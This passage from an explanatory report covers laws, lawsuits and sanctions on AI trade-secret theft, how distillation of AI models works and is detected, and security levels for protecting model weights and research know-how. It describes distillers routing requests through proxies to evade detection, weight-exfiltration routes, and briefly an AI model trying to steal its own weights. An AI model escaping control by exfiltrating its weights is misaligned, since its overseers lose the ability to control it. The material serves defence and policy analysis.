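These alternatives may be one reason why section 2 has seen so little use. Assisting a foreign intelligence service also carries up to 14 years in prison, and prosecutors do not have to prove that anything was a trade secret. But the link to the service can be hard to prove. The Home Office's *Final stage impact assessment* (2026) says this is particularly true of bodies that act for a state without belonging to it, and that proving the link in court may expose sensitive intelligence. The new National Security (State Threats) Act 2026 lets the government designate such bodies, as the law firm Gherson explains in *The National Security (State Threats) Act 2026 explained*. Prosecutors can then charge people who assist a designated body,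 and do not have to prove that the body is an intelligence service.

### Germany and the Netherlands

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive, adopted in 2016, gives companies similar civil remedies throughout the Union. A company can ask a court to stop the use of its secret, order the recall of products that depend on it and award damages. The directive does not create any crimes, so an engineer who steals a training method may face a different maximum sentence in Germany than in the Netherlands.

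Germany's Trade Secrets Act of 2019 sets a maximum of three years in prison for ordinary theft of a trade secret. The maximum rises to five years if the thief acts commercially, uses the secret abroad, or discloses it knowing that someone else will use it abroad. For disclosure, knowing about the foreign use is enough, as it has been in South Korea since 2025. Prosecutors do not have to prove any benefit to a foreign state.

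German prosecutors can also charge people who collect information for a foreign intelligence service. This offence carries up to five years in prison, or up to ten in especially serious cases, and the information does not have to be a trade secret. In April 2022 a court in Munich gave a one-year suspended sentence to a Russian researcher at the University of Augsburg who had passed information on aerospace research, including Europe's Ariane rocket, to a Russian intelligence officer. An AI researcher who did the same with unpublished results could face this charge even if the university had no secrecy measures. But the charge requires a connection to an intelligence service, so it would not cover an engineer who took a model to a private start-up abroad.

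The Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, yet under Dutch law an employee who discloses a company's secrets faces at most six months in prison, and can be prosecuted only if the company files a complaint. Since 15 May 2025, a broader espionage law has covered people who pass on sensitive information or do other work for a foreign government in a way that could seriously harm Dutch interests. The maximum sentence is usually eight years, rising to 12 in the most serious cases. The information need not be a state secret, so AI research could qualify if its loss would be damaging enough.

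In July 2025 a Dutch court sentenced a Russian engineer who had worked at ASML and the chipmaker NXP to three years in prison for passing chip-making information to Russia in breach of sanctions. His conduct came before the new espionage law. The sanctions charge carried a much higher maximum sentence than the old company-secrets offence, but it would not have been available if he had sent the same files to a company in a country that was not under sanctions.

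Neither country has an official list of technologies whose theft carries higher penalties. Stealing an AI model would fall under the same provisions as stealing a design for a machine.

### Maximum penalties and sentences imposed

The table compares maximum prison terms with sentences from recent or well-known cases. Some defendants committed several offences, so their total sentence could exceed the maximum for a single offence.

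| Jurisdiction and offence | Maximum prison term | Sentences imposed |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, core-technology secret for use abroad | 10 years | 10 years (five offences); 6, 3 and 2 years |
| United States, economic espionage | 15 years | 15 years (Walter Liew) |
| United States, trade-secret theft | 10 years | 46 months; 24 months (conspiracy); 1 year less a day (Ding) |
| South Korea, theft for use abroad | 30 years for core technology, 15 for other trade secrets | 7 years; 18 months |
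| Japan, trade-secret theft | 10 years | 2 years 6 months, suspended |
| United Kingdom, trade-secret theft for a foreign power | 14 years | None known |
| Germany, trade-secret theft for use abroad | 5 years | No example given |
| Germany, work for a foreign intelligence service | 10 years in especially serious cases | 1 year, suspended |
| Netherlands, breach of sanctions | 6 years | 3 years |

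These cases are too few and too selectively reported to support an average sentence or a ranking of the countries by severity. Journalists tend to report on cases involving large companies, Chinese buyers or unusual punishments. South Korean police alone counted 27 cases of technology leaking abroad in 2024, according to Financial News, but the table includes only two South Korean sentences. Appeals may also change some of the results.

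Even so, most sentences will probably be well below the maximum. Lawmakers set maximums for the worst cases, such as a ring that sells a vital military technology to an enemy. The typical defendant is an engineer with a long career and no criminal record, who may have confessed or settled with the employer. Courts in many countries treat a clean record as a reason for leniency. Since almost every engineer has one, this leniency can apply to nearly everyone the law is meant to deter. South Korea's 2024 guidelines therefore stopped treating a clean record as a main reason for suspending the sentence in technology cases.

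Rules on suspended sentences can also weaken the deterrent effect of a high maximum sentence. Japanese and South Korean courts can suspend prison terms of up to three years, and German courts can suspend terms of up to two. Quan's sentence was short enough to suspend. South Korea's minimum sentence for taking a core technology abroad is three years, so someone convicted of it may still avoid prison.

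The expected time in prison is

p × (1 − v) × T

where p is the chance of conviction, v the chance that the court suspends the sentence, and T its length. Suppose an engineer expects a 30 per cent chance of conviction, a sentence of two and a half years and a 60 per cent chance of suspension. The expected time in prison is 0.3 × 0.4 × 2.5, or 0.3 years, which is less than four months. If courts never suspended such sentences, it would be nine months. Raising the legal maximum from 10 years to 15 would change nothing unless judges also imposed longer terms or suspended fewer of them. These figures are invented, and they leave out fines and the loss of a career, which may worry an engineer more than prison.

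The value of stolen information is often hard to establish, which makes a long sentence difficult to justify. In the American case that ended in a 24-month sentence, the defendant sent undercover agents a 66-page proposal for a battery assembly line, priced at more than $15 million, according to the US Department of Justice. The proposal contained at least half a dozen of the victim's drawings, but the price was for the whole assembly line, so it does not show what the drawings were worth. The value of an AI training method is also hard to establish, because it has no list price.

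Courts may also see little evidence that anyone used the secret. Most of these laws punish copying or disclosure alone, so prosecutors can win a conviction without proving use, but a judge may be reluctant to impose a long sentence for harm that might never happen. In the Samsung cases, evidence of use came from former employees who described in court how CXMT had developed its memory chips. Without such a witness, an AI developer would struggle to prove that a competitor had used its training method. The method leaves no obvious trace in the finished model, and the competitor can keep its training code and records in a country where investigators cannot search for them.

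## Civil suits, limits on changing jobs, and sanctions

A company that suspects a theft can sue without waiting for a prosecutor, and an American judge can order an engineer to hand over his devices and passwords within days. A civil claim also needs less proof than a criminal charge, although the company has to pay for the case and find the evidence itself. Holding the engineer's new employer responsible is much harder. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, quickly won an emergency order against a former engineer in 2025, but its suit against OpenAI, which had offered him a job, failed in June 2026.

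Courts have little power over a company abroad that benefits from a theft. The United States has begun to impose sanctions on such companies, including five Chinese entities tied to Linwei Ding. All of these laws apply poorly to distillation, because a company that distils a model collects answers the developer sells and never accesses the weights.

### What a court can order

Taiwan's Trade Secrets Act and the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 offer similar remedies.

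| | Taiwan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | Stop or prevent a violation; destroy products that result from it | Stop or prevent a violation; take steps to protect the secret |
| Basic damages | The holder's loss or the violator's profit | The holder's loss plus any further gain to the violator, or a reasonable royalty |
| Increase for deliberate violations | Up to three times the proven damage in total | Up to twice the damages on top |
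| Time limit | Two years after the holder learns of the violation and who committed it, and no more than ten years after the violation | Three years after the holder discovers the violation or should have done so |

Under either law, a company that proves $10 million in damages can receive up to $30 million. But a court can multiply only what the company has proved, and the loss from a stolen training method is hard to measure. Taiwan's act helps a little by letting the court treat all of the violator's revenue from the violation as profit if the violator cannot prove its costs.

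The American act also allows a court, in extraordinary circumstances, to seize property without warning the other side. The company must show, among other things, that the person has the secret and would probably hide it, destroy it or ignore an ordinary order. The court then holds a hearing within seven days. Taiwanese courts can issue temporary orders to prevent serious harm and can secure evidence before a trial, with police help if the other side resists. These measures are of little use against a copy on a server in another country.

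The NT$100 million payment to TSMC in the Tokyo Electron judgment was a condition for suspending the subsidiary's criminal fine, not an award of civil damages. The amount is therefore little evidence of what TSMC could have won in a civil suit, and the companies' settlement makes such a suit unlikely.

### xAI's suits against an engineer and OpenAI

xAI sued Xuechen Li, who had worked on its chatbot Grok, in August 2025. It alleged that he had uploaded Grok's entire source code to a personal cloud account around the time he accepted a job at OpenAI. Li denies wrongdoing.

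Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California issued an emergency order on 2 September. The *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required Li to give up control of his devices and online accounts for up to 14 days so that examiners could find and delete xAI's material. He had to provide his passwords, list everywhere he had stored the material, answer written questions under oath within seven days and testify within ten. Until xAI confirmed the deletion, he could not work on generative AI for any competitor or discuss the subject with a competitor's staff, suppliers or customers.

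A criminal investigation complicated the case. According to Li's filings, the FBI had searched his home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued. If he told xAI where he had stored its files, prosecutors could use the answer against him. On 9 September Lin ruled that Li could refuse to answer individual questions for that reason, according to *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* by the law firm Beck Reed Riden. A company that reports a theft to the police may therefore learn less from its civil suit, at least at first.

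OpenAI withdrew its offer to Li. xAI also sued OpenAI in September 2025, citing eight employees who had left for OpenAI around the same time. Lin dismissed that suit in February 2026, writing that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). She gave xAI three weeks to amend its complaint. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that when xAI asked for six months to investigate, she replied that it should have looked into the facts before suing.

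The amended complaint focused on a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI argued that OpenAI wanted to learn about Grok 4, particularly its reinforcement learning. On 15 June 2026 Lin dismissed the case for good. She found that employers routinely ask candidates about their past work, and that doing so does not show OpenAI pushed Li to reveal anything confidential (Stempel, 2026, *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). xAI also failed to show that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed a secret.

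To succeed, xAI would have needed facts about OpenAI's own conduct. Beck Reed Riden's examples are a recruiter telling candidates to bring confidential files, a job offer that depended on secrets, or an OpenAI product that reflected xAI's work. The firm also points out that xAI's early success against Li weakened its case against OpenAI. Li never started the job, so there was little reason to think OpenAI had used anything he took. The early success was still good for xAI's security, since keeping the code away from a competitor is worth more than a claim for damages after the competitor has used it.

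### Showing that a competitor used the secret

A company that wants to prove a competitor used its trade secrets usually needs the competitor's internal records, but it can demand them only if its complaint avoids dismissal. American courts sometimes accept indirect evidence instead. In a 2019 case, the self-driving car company WeRide accused a former chief executive of taking its source code to a competitor, AllRide. AllRide demonstrated advanced driving abilities ten weeks after a former employee's last day at WeRide, and an expert said it could not have developed them independently in that time. AllRide had also put its radar in the same unusual position on the roof as WeRide. The court found this evidence sufficient for a preliminary injunction.

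An AI developer would find it harder to use this argument. Its competitors release better models every few months, so a sudden improvement is weak evidence of theft. A competitor may also have found the same idea independently.

In July 2026 the Ninth Circuit also clarified that the plaintiff has to prove that a claimed secret could not have been found lawfully. It overturned a $40 million verdict for Comet Technologies USA because the trial court had required the defendant, XP Power, to prove that others could have discovered or reverse-engineered the technology, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict*. This burden may decide a case about AI research, because laboratories publish many of their methods and often rediscover one another's ideas.

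In Taiwan, once the holder of a secret has made an initial case that someone violated it, a defendant who denies this must explain why in detail. If the defendant refuses without good reason, the court may accept the holder's account. This could help a Taiwanese AI developer that cannot see inside a competitor's training system, if the competitor is within the court's reach.

Suing on suspicion can also be expensive, because an American court can make a company that sues in bad faith pay the other side's legal fees. OpenAI asked for its fees in its answer to xAI's suit, although courts rarely award them. Apple is also suing OpenAI over confidential information that former Apple employees allegedly misused, but Law360's *Quinn Emanuel To Rep OpenAI In Apple Trade Secrets Fight* describes a dispute about consumer hardware, so the case may not settle much about AI models.

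### Non-compete clauses and engineers' memories

A company can avoid the question of use if it keeps a departing engineer away from competitors altogether. Taiwan allows this under conditions set out in its Labor Standards Act. A clause that restricts work after an employee leaves is valid only if:

- the employer has a legitimate business interest to protect
- the employee's job gave access to the employer's trade secrets
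- the period, area, type of work and list of competitors are reasonable
- the employer pays reasonable compensation for the restriction.

The restriction can last at most two years, and the monthly compensation must be at least half of the employee's average monthly wage. For an engineer who earned NT$200,000 a month, a two-year clause would cost the employer at least NT$2.4 million (about US$75,000). A large company could easily pay that to protect an important training method, but a start-up could not pay it for every researcher who leaves.

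California, home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, makes almost all non-compete clauses void, even if the employee signed one in another state. Its courts also reject the doctrine of "inevitable disclosure", under which some other courts restrict an employee whose new job would inevitably draw on the old employer's secrets. According to Beck Reed Riden, neither possessing a trade secret nor being likely to use it in future is enough for liability in California. The federal act similarly requires a judge who sets conditions on someone's employment to rely on evidence of threatened misuse, not merely on what the person knows.

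Lin could restrict Li's work because she had evidence about files, and her restrictions were to end once xAI confirmed that he no longer had the files. If Li had memorised a training method instead, there would have been nothing to delete and no way to confirm that he had forgotten it. A judge could still forbid him to use the method, but the order would have to describe it. A narrow description would leave him free to use a close variant, while a broad one could stop him from working in his field. Nobody could tell whether he was avoiding an approach because his old employer had tried it and failed, or because he had concluded himself that it would fail.

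Courts can deal more easily with software that contains a secret than with an engineer who remembers one. They can order a company to delete a model or shut down an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, but they can only tell the engineer not to use what he remembers. According to Faegre Drinker's *Defendants’ AI Agent’s Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026), a federal magistrate judge in California found in July 2026 that a former employee and his new company had violated an emergency order by continuing to run AI agents that they had built with his old employer's information or that still had access to it. The judge rejected his attempt to distinguish the agents' actions from his own.

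### Sanctions on the companies that benefit

Ding's conviction did not affect the Chinese company he had founded or the investors who supported it. On 19 October 2026 the US State Department imposed sanctions on them under the US Congress' *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (2023). IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) gives the grounds for each listing:

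| Entity | Ground for the listing |
|---|---|
| Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, founded by Ding | Knowingly took part in the theft or benefited from it |
| MiraclePlus, a venture capital firm in Beijing | Gave financial or other support connected to the theft |
| Two funds that MiraclePlus manages | Ownership or control links to MiraclePlus |
| Zhiyuan Enterprise, wholly owned by one of the funds | The same |

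Ding applied to MiraclePlus's programme for start-ups, citing his experience with Google's internal technology, and MiraclePlus gave his company, Zhisuan, seed money in return for a stake. The State Department said he had promoted Zhisuan's ability to copy Google's AI infrastructure for use in China.

The sanctions freeze the five entities' property in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with them, except to import goods. American banks also face limits on lending to them, according to a copy of the listing in Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026). Americans may not buy significant amounts of the entities' shares or debt, as China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports. People have until 19 January 2027 to wind down some existing dealings with the entities, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions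 Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026).

The government needed much less proof than in Ding's trial. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress and the President Act to Protect America's Intellectual Property* (2023) sets out the main test. The president must find that a foreign person knowingly took part in or benefited from a significant theft of American trade secrets. The theft must have contributed materially to, or be reasonably likely to cause, a significant threat to national security, foreign policy, the economy or financial stability. It must also have happened on or after 5 January 2023, which excludes the first months of Ding's uploads. The president must then choose five sanctions from a list, according to JD Supra.

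To impose sanctions, the government does not have to convince a jury or show that a foreign state would benefit, the point on which the espionage charges against Ding failed. A jury had found that Ding stole the secrets, but his trial did not decide what MiraclePlus knew about them. The lawyer Rice (2023) warned in *Parties Will Face Barriers Challenging Trade Secret Sanctions* that the act gives those on the list little opportunity to challenge the decision. This makes sanctions quicker than a trial and increases the risk of punishing an investor who did not know about the theft.

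China's commerce ministry expressed "firm opposition" the next day and promised unspecified "necessary measures", according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The ministry said China's progress in AI came from long-term research and had nothing to do with stolen secrets. The same report says the Justice Department is appealing Ding's acquittal on the espionage charges.

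Foley & Lardner's *The First Use of Economic Sanctions to Target Intellectual Property Theft* argues that sanctions fill a gap because lawsuits and prosecutions often fail when the people who benefit from the theft are beyond the reach of American courts. The government first used the act in February 2026, against a Russian, his company Operation Zero and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates. According to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026), those sanctioned had brokered trade secrets stolen from an American company.

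The effect of the October sanctions on each entity depends on its ties to the United States. They may barely affect a young company with Chinese customers and no American assets. One of the sanctioned funds is also known as "Miracle Plus RMB Fund I", which suggests it raises money in Chinese currency. MiraclePlus itself is more exposed, because start-ups that want American investors or customers may now avoid it. The strongest deterrent effect may be on other investors, who now have a reason to ask founders where their technology came from.

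### How distillation works

A company that distils a model sends it a large number of questions, saves the answers and trains its own model, the "student", to give similar ones. For N questions x with answers y, training adjusts the student's weights θ to make this quantity as small as possible:

L(θ) = −(1/N) × Σ log P(y | x, θ)

Here P is the probability that the student would give the original model's answer. L is large when the student assigns those answers a low probability, and shrinks as it learns to produce them. If the answers include step-by-step reasoning, the student can learn how to approach a problem as well as what to conclude. The student does not need the original model's weights, architecture or training data.

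AI developers often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models without permission. They had allegedly generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026), OpenAI told a US House committee that people linked to DeepSeek had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and collected its models' answers for training.

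In September, a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named the three companies that Anthropic had accused, plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these six companies extracted billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of their AI development.

The public evidence does not establish how much distillation contributed to the Chinese models. The advisory and Anthropic's figures describe campaigns against American models, but they do not measure distillation's role in China's AI sector, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes. Some of the advisory's dates are also puzzling. It says that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5,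 which came out later in 2025, months after the first version of R1.

### Why trade-secret law fits distillation poorly

A developer's weights can be a trade secret, but a company that distils the model obtains only its answers. The developer sells those answers to millions of customers, so they are not secret. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, reverse engineering is also not an improper way to learn a secret. In Taiwan, too, a developer would have to identify a secret that the other company had taken.

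Developers have some counter-arguments. Opening accounts under false names is misrepresentation, which is improper under the American act. Many developers also hide their models' detailed reasoning from customers, so a company that tricks a model into revealing it may have obtained something secret. In *Compulife v. Newman*, a 2020 case about insurance quotes, a federal appeal court held that copying enough of a database could violate a trade secret even if the public could request each quote individually. It is unclear whether a court would extend this reasoning to a model, which is not a database of stored answers. Even if it did, the developer would have to connect the copied answers to abilities in the finished student model.

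Contracts are a more direct basis for a claim. Anthropic says the campaigns broke its terms of service and its ban on access from China. Without going to court, a developer can close an account that breaks its terms, but it would struggle to collect damages from a customer who used a false name. The contract also binds only the customer who accepted it, not someone who buys saved answers from that customer.

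New American measures would avoid some of these problems by targeting distillation itself. Huxiu reported in July 2026 that the House had passed a bill that would use export controls and sanctions to deter the theft of American AI models, and that a White House memorandum had declared foreign distillation campaigns a threat to national security. The bill had not become law by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged the government to pass it. Hansen also wants the government to put the Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the government had not done so as of October. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China has threatened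 countermeasures if the United States tries to hold back Chinese AI models.

A listing could cut a laboratory off from American technology without proof that anyone stole a trade secret. The existing sanctions act does require trade secret theft, so it may not cover distillation.

### How providers detect and limit distillation

Anthropic's figures work out to an average of about 670 exchanges per account. A busy programmer could send that many, so a provider has to find groups of accounts that behave alike. The American agencies advise companies to look for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits, and for individual subscriptions with as much traffic as a whole business.

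The laboratories spread their requests across several routes to avoid this kind of detection. According to the advisory, they use the developers' own interfaces, cloud providers and resellers that hide who the customer is. They also buy access through proxy services called "transfer stations" and switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. Each provider may see only part of a campaign, so the agencies want model developers, cloud companies and resellers to share information.

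They also recommend subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers, so that the student model learns less. This could harm innocent customers. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to distillers. A detector that catches 95 per cent of the distillers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other accounts would flag 950 distillers and 9,990 honest customers, so more than nine in ten of the accounts receiving worse answers would belong to honest customers. The laboratories may notice the change anyway, since the advisory says they check the quality of the answers they collect.

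A company can also reveal less to all its users. According to Zhou, Anthropic introduced a feature called "preserved thinking" in October 2026, which stops users from editing the history of a conversation to extract the model's reasoning. It also strengthened the isolation between its models. Such limits do not require the company to identify the distillers, but they can inconvenience customers who edit conversations for legitimate reasons.

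None of these measures prevents a laboratory from buying conversations that other people have already had with a model, a practice that Martindale describes as hard to stop. The laboratory does not need an account, and the provider sees only ordinary use by genuine customers.

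## Technical defences for model weights and research know-how

A developer can keep a model's weights on a few guarded servers, control who reads them and limit how fast data can leave. It has much less control over research know-how. RAND defined five security levels for weights in 2024, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published a parallel scale for algorithmic insights on 20 July 2026. The lower levels of both scales are mostly ordinary good practice. The highest levels would change how a laboratory works, and some of the equipment they require does not exist yet.

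### Five classes of attacker

RAND based its scale on interviews with 32 experts, 18 of whom worked or had worked at leading AI companies. It identified 38 ways someone could gain access to a model's weights and sorted them into nine categories, which range from software flaws to bribery, supply-chain tampering and armed break-ins. Most have already succeeded against real organisations. Many also work independently of the others, so a company with excellent software security can still lose a model because someone left a copy on a less secure server.

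The scale matches each security level to a class of attacker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same five classes.

| Level | People and time | Budget for the operation | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| SL2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
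| SL3 | Ten professionals, several months, or one insider | Up to $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | 100 specialists, one year, with a state's resources | Up to $10 million | Intelligence agencies in their routine operations |
| SL5 | 1,000 leading specialists, several years, with a state's resources | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states in their top-priority operations |

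An insider has far less money and expertise than a crime syndicate but starts with access. The two share a class because stopping either takes a similar investment. Eight of the 38 attack routes are probably infeasible for the first three classes of attacker but feasible for states, so a company that prepares only for criminals and its own staff may overlook those eight.

None of the levels guarantees complete safety. A system at SL4 should stop most routine operations by leading states, but each of the top cyber powers can mount more than 100 such operations a year. SL5 is defined more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations.

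### What each level adds

The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL3 also has the defences of SL1 and SL2. The table gives some of the main additions.

| Level | Main additions for protecting weights | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Log-ins with more than a password; access limited to what each job requires | Not specified |
| SL2 | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; logs of all sensitive interactions; outside security reviews | Not specified |
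| SL3 | Access only through software that makes copying difficult; approval by several people for sensitive actions; a programme against insider theft | 2 |
| SL4 | Isolated storage; hardware that limits how fast data can leave; encryption of weights while in use | 4 |
| SL5 | A completely isolated network; supervision of everyone with access; mathematical verification of key hardware | 8 |

The step from SL2 to SL3 matters most for the kind of theft that reaches the courts. SL2 does not address insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. Linwei Ding, a Google insider, would belong to the class of attacker that SL3 is meant to stop.

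At SL4, the security team stops trusting software and general-purpose hardware at critical points. One of the main additions is confidential computing, in which a chip keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected area. An intruder who controls the rest of the computer cannot read the weights. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step, although in mid-2024 it was not ready for commercial use.

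The number of layers doubles with each level from SL3 onwards. If each layer has an even chance of stopping an attacker and the layers fail independently, the attacker would get through two layers one time in four, four layers one time in 16, and eight layers one time in 256. But if a single administrator can switch off six of the eight layers, an attacker who bribes that administrator faces only two.

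The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some also wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others called unnecessary or unworkable. Interfaces that do not permit copying can narrow the disagreement over access.

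### Why a slow connection protects weights but not ideas

From SL4 onwards, hardware limits how fast data can leave the system that stores the weights. The time needed to send a file is

t = 8 × S / r

where S is the file's size in bytes, r is the speed of the connection in bits per second, and a byte has eight bits. Through a connection limited to 1 megabit per second, a terabyte of weights takes about 93 days. A 20-kilobyte note, which is long enough to explain a new training method, takes 0.16 seconds.

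| What leaves | Size | At 1 megabit per second | At 32 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 1 terabyte | 93 days | 2.9 days |
| 14,000 pages of plain text | About 42 megabytes | 5.6 minutes | 10.5 seconds |
| Research note | 20 kilobytes | 0.16 seconds | 0.005 seconds |

The roughly 14,000 pages that Ding took, if saved as plain text at 3 kilobytes a page, would pass through the slower connection in less than six minutes. Delaying the note for a day would require a limit of less than two bits per second, which is too slow for anyone to use a model. Rate limits can therefore protect weights but not ideas. They also do little against distillation, which requires only the model's answers.

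Even for weights, the bandwidth limit restricts legitimate work. If 10,000 AI agents inside a laboratory each receive 100 tokens a second from a model, at four bytes a token, together they need 32 megabits per second. A thief with full use of that connection could remove a terabyte in about three days. If nine-tenths of the tokens are the model's intermediate reasoning and the laboratory deletes them before transmission, the agents need only 3.2 megabits per second and the theft takes 29 days.

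The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about this trade-off. Some considered rate limits an extremely useful defence that would barely affect legitimate users, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm normal use. The example suggests that both groups could be right about different laboratories, because the result depends on the model's size and how much output its users need.

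A delay also helps only if someone notices the theft in time. Google took 19 months to discover Ding's main series of uploads, and at 1 megabit per second a thief could have removed six terabytes in that period. A laboratory therefore has to account for the data leaving its system as well as limit the transfer speed. Smaller models would weaken the defence further. If a developer fitted the same abilities into 50 gigabytes, a thief could remove the weights in less than five days at the same speed.

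### A draft standard for SL5

In 2024 RAND judged that no organisation could yet achieve SL5. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have since published a first draft of the requirements for reaching it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 that wants leading laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The security chief of OpenAI and the deputy security chief of Anthropic contributed but do not necessarily endorse every requirement.

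The draft, dated March 2026, concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. It is intended mainly for laboratories whose AI systems are close to doing AI research on their own. The draft forbids any connection between the protected network and the outside world, so customers could not use a model that runs there, but a laboratory at that stage may gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it.

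The weights would sit in "weight enclaves" inside the network. Each enclave would occupy a single site and have a physical limit on the speed of outgoing data. Anything too large for that connection would have to travel on encrypted drives. Enclaves would run only code that the laboratory had tested and digitally signed, which would rule out interactive programming. Researchers and AI agents could try out new code in confined environments elsewhere on the isolated network.

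The buildings would resemble the secure rooms where American agencies handle secret intelligence. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones would be forbidden, and there would be windows only where safety codes require them. Shielded cabinets would cut the power of radio signals escaping from the servers by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion. At least two authorised people would have to be present at all times.

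The company would sort its jobs into five levels of sensitivity. People in the two highest levels would go through interviews and reference checks, and those in the highest would be screened again every 13 months. Operations on the weights would need approval from two people, one from the highest level.

Thiergart and colleagues are open about what is still missing:

- Chips do not yet have all the required protections. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation depends on the computer's main processor, and commercial security designs do not cover physical attacks.
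- Private background checks may not be good enough to find a foreign agent, so companies may need the government's help. Privacy laws in states such as California could also limit how closely they monitor staff.
- Nobody has a reliable way to detect training data that an attacker has altered in order to sabotage a model.
- The draft does not set a speed limit for outgoing data, because the right figure depends on the model's size and the expected attackers.

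These rules may also make it impossible to train one model at several sites, because the sites would normally exchange data constantly and enclaves cannot connect directly to each other. One speculative solution is to carry drives between them once a day.

The missing chip features will probably take longest. Manufacturers have to include them in the design before production starts, so a laboratory that wants them in 2029 has to negotiate years earlier. Later versions of the draft are meant to cover measures aimed specifically at an AI model that tries to steal its own weights, although many defences against spies would help against such a model too.

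### Protecting research know-how

A laboratory that reached SL5 for its weights could still lose its best training method through a casual conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 routes to algorithmic insights, in the same nine categories as the routes to weights. They carried over 38 routes from the earlier framework and added six, including surveillance and leaks by former employees.

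The 20 experts in the study considered several attack routes feasible even for the weakest attackers. These routes depend mainly on the defender's mistakes, such as exposed passwords or badly configured systems. The workshop participants worried most about spies who work through people, and about employees who unintentionally give away information.

The insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, correspond to the same five classes of attacker. They supplement suitable protection for the weights, but a company does not need the same level for both. It could choose SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights if it thought spies were more likely to target the weights.

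| Level | Examples of measures for insights | How the company divides knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Software that detects intrusions on important computers | No formal division |
| ISL2 | Encrypted devices; exit procedures for departing staff; security training | Teams share sensitive research only with people who need it |
| ISL3 | No personal devices or removable storage for research; labels on sensitive documents; monitoring for unusual behaviour | Formal compartments, each with a list of authorised people |
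| ISL4 | Soundproof and shielded rooms; no AI coding assistants that run outside the company's systems; travel rules | Encryption and operating systems keep compartments apart |
| ISL5 | No remote work on protected insights; government-style vetting; on-site living quarters | Nobody works in more than one top compartment, and compartments have separate suppliers |

ISL1 and ISL2 would interfere little with daily work, and leading developers may already have many of the measures. ISL2 would still have tightened access to many of the documents that Ding took from Google. ISL3 is more noticeable, but defence contractors and other companies with sensitive work already operate similarly.

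### How compartmentalisation limits a leak

Compartmentalisation means dividing knowledge so that each person or system holds only the part they need. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues organise their scale around it because people have to know an idea to use it, so a company cannot lock it away like a file. The company can still limit how many people know each idea and how many ideas each person knows.

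In a hypothetical laboratory with 300 researchers and 12 secret methods, each researcher has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking everything they know in a given year. If everyone knows all 12 methods, any leak exposes all of them. The chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26 per cent, so the laboratory would lose an average of 3.1 methods a year.

Now suppose it divides the researchers into six groups of 50 and gives each group two of the methods. The chance that somebody leaks something is still 26 per cent, but a single leaker can reveal only two methods. The chance that any given method leaks falls to 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5 per cent, so the expected loss drops to 0.6 methods a year.

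The same division also makes research harder. Twelve methods can form 66 pairs, and in the open laboratory any researcher might notice that two of them work well together. In the divided laboratory, only six of those pairs fall within a single group. Managers who belong to several groups could spot some of the other 60, but they would also be more valuable targets for a spy.

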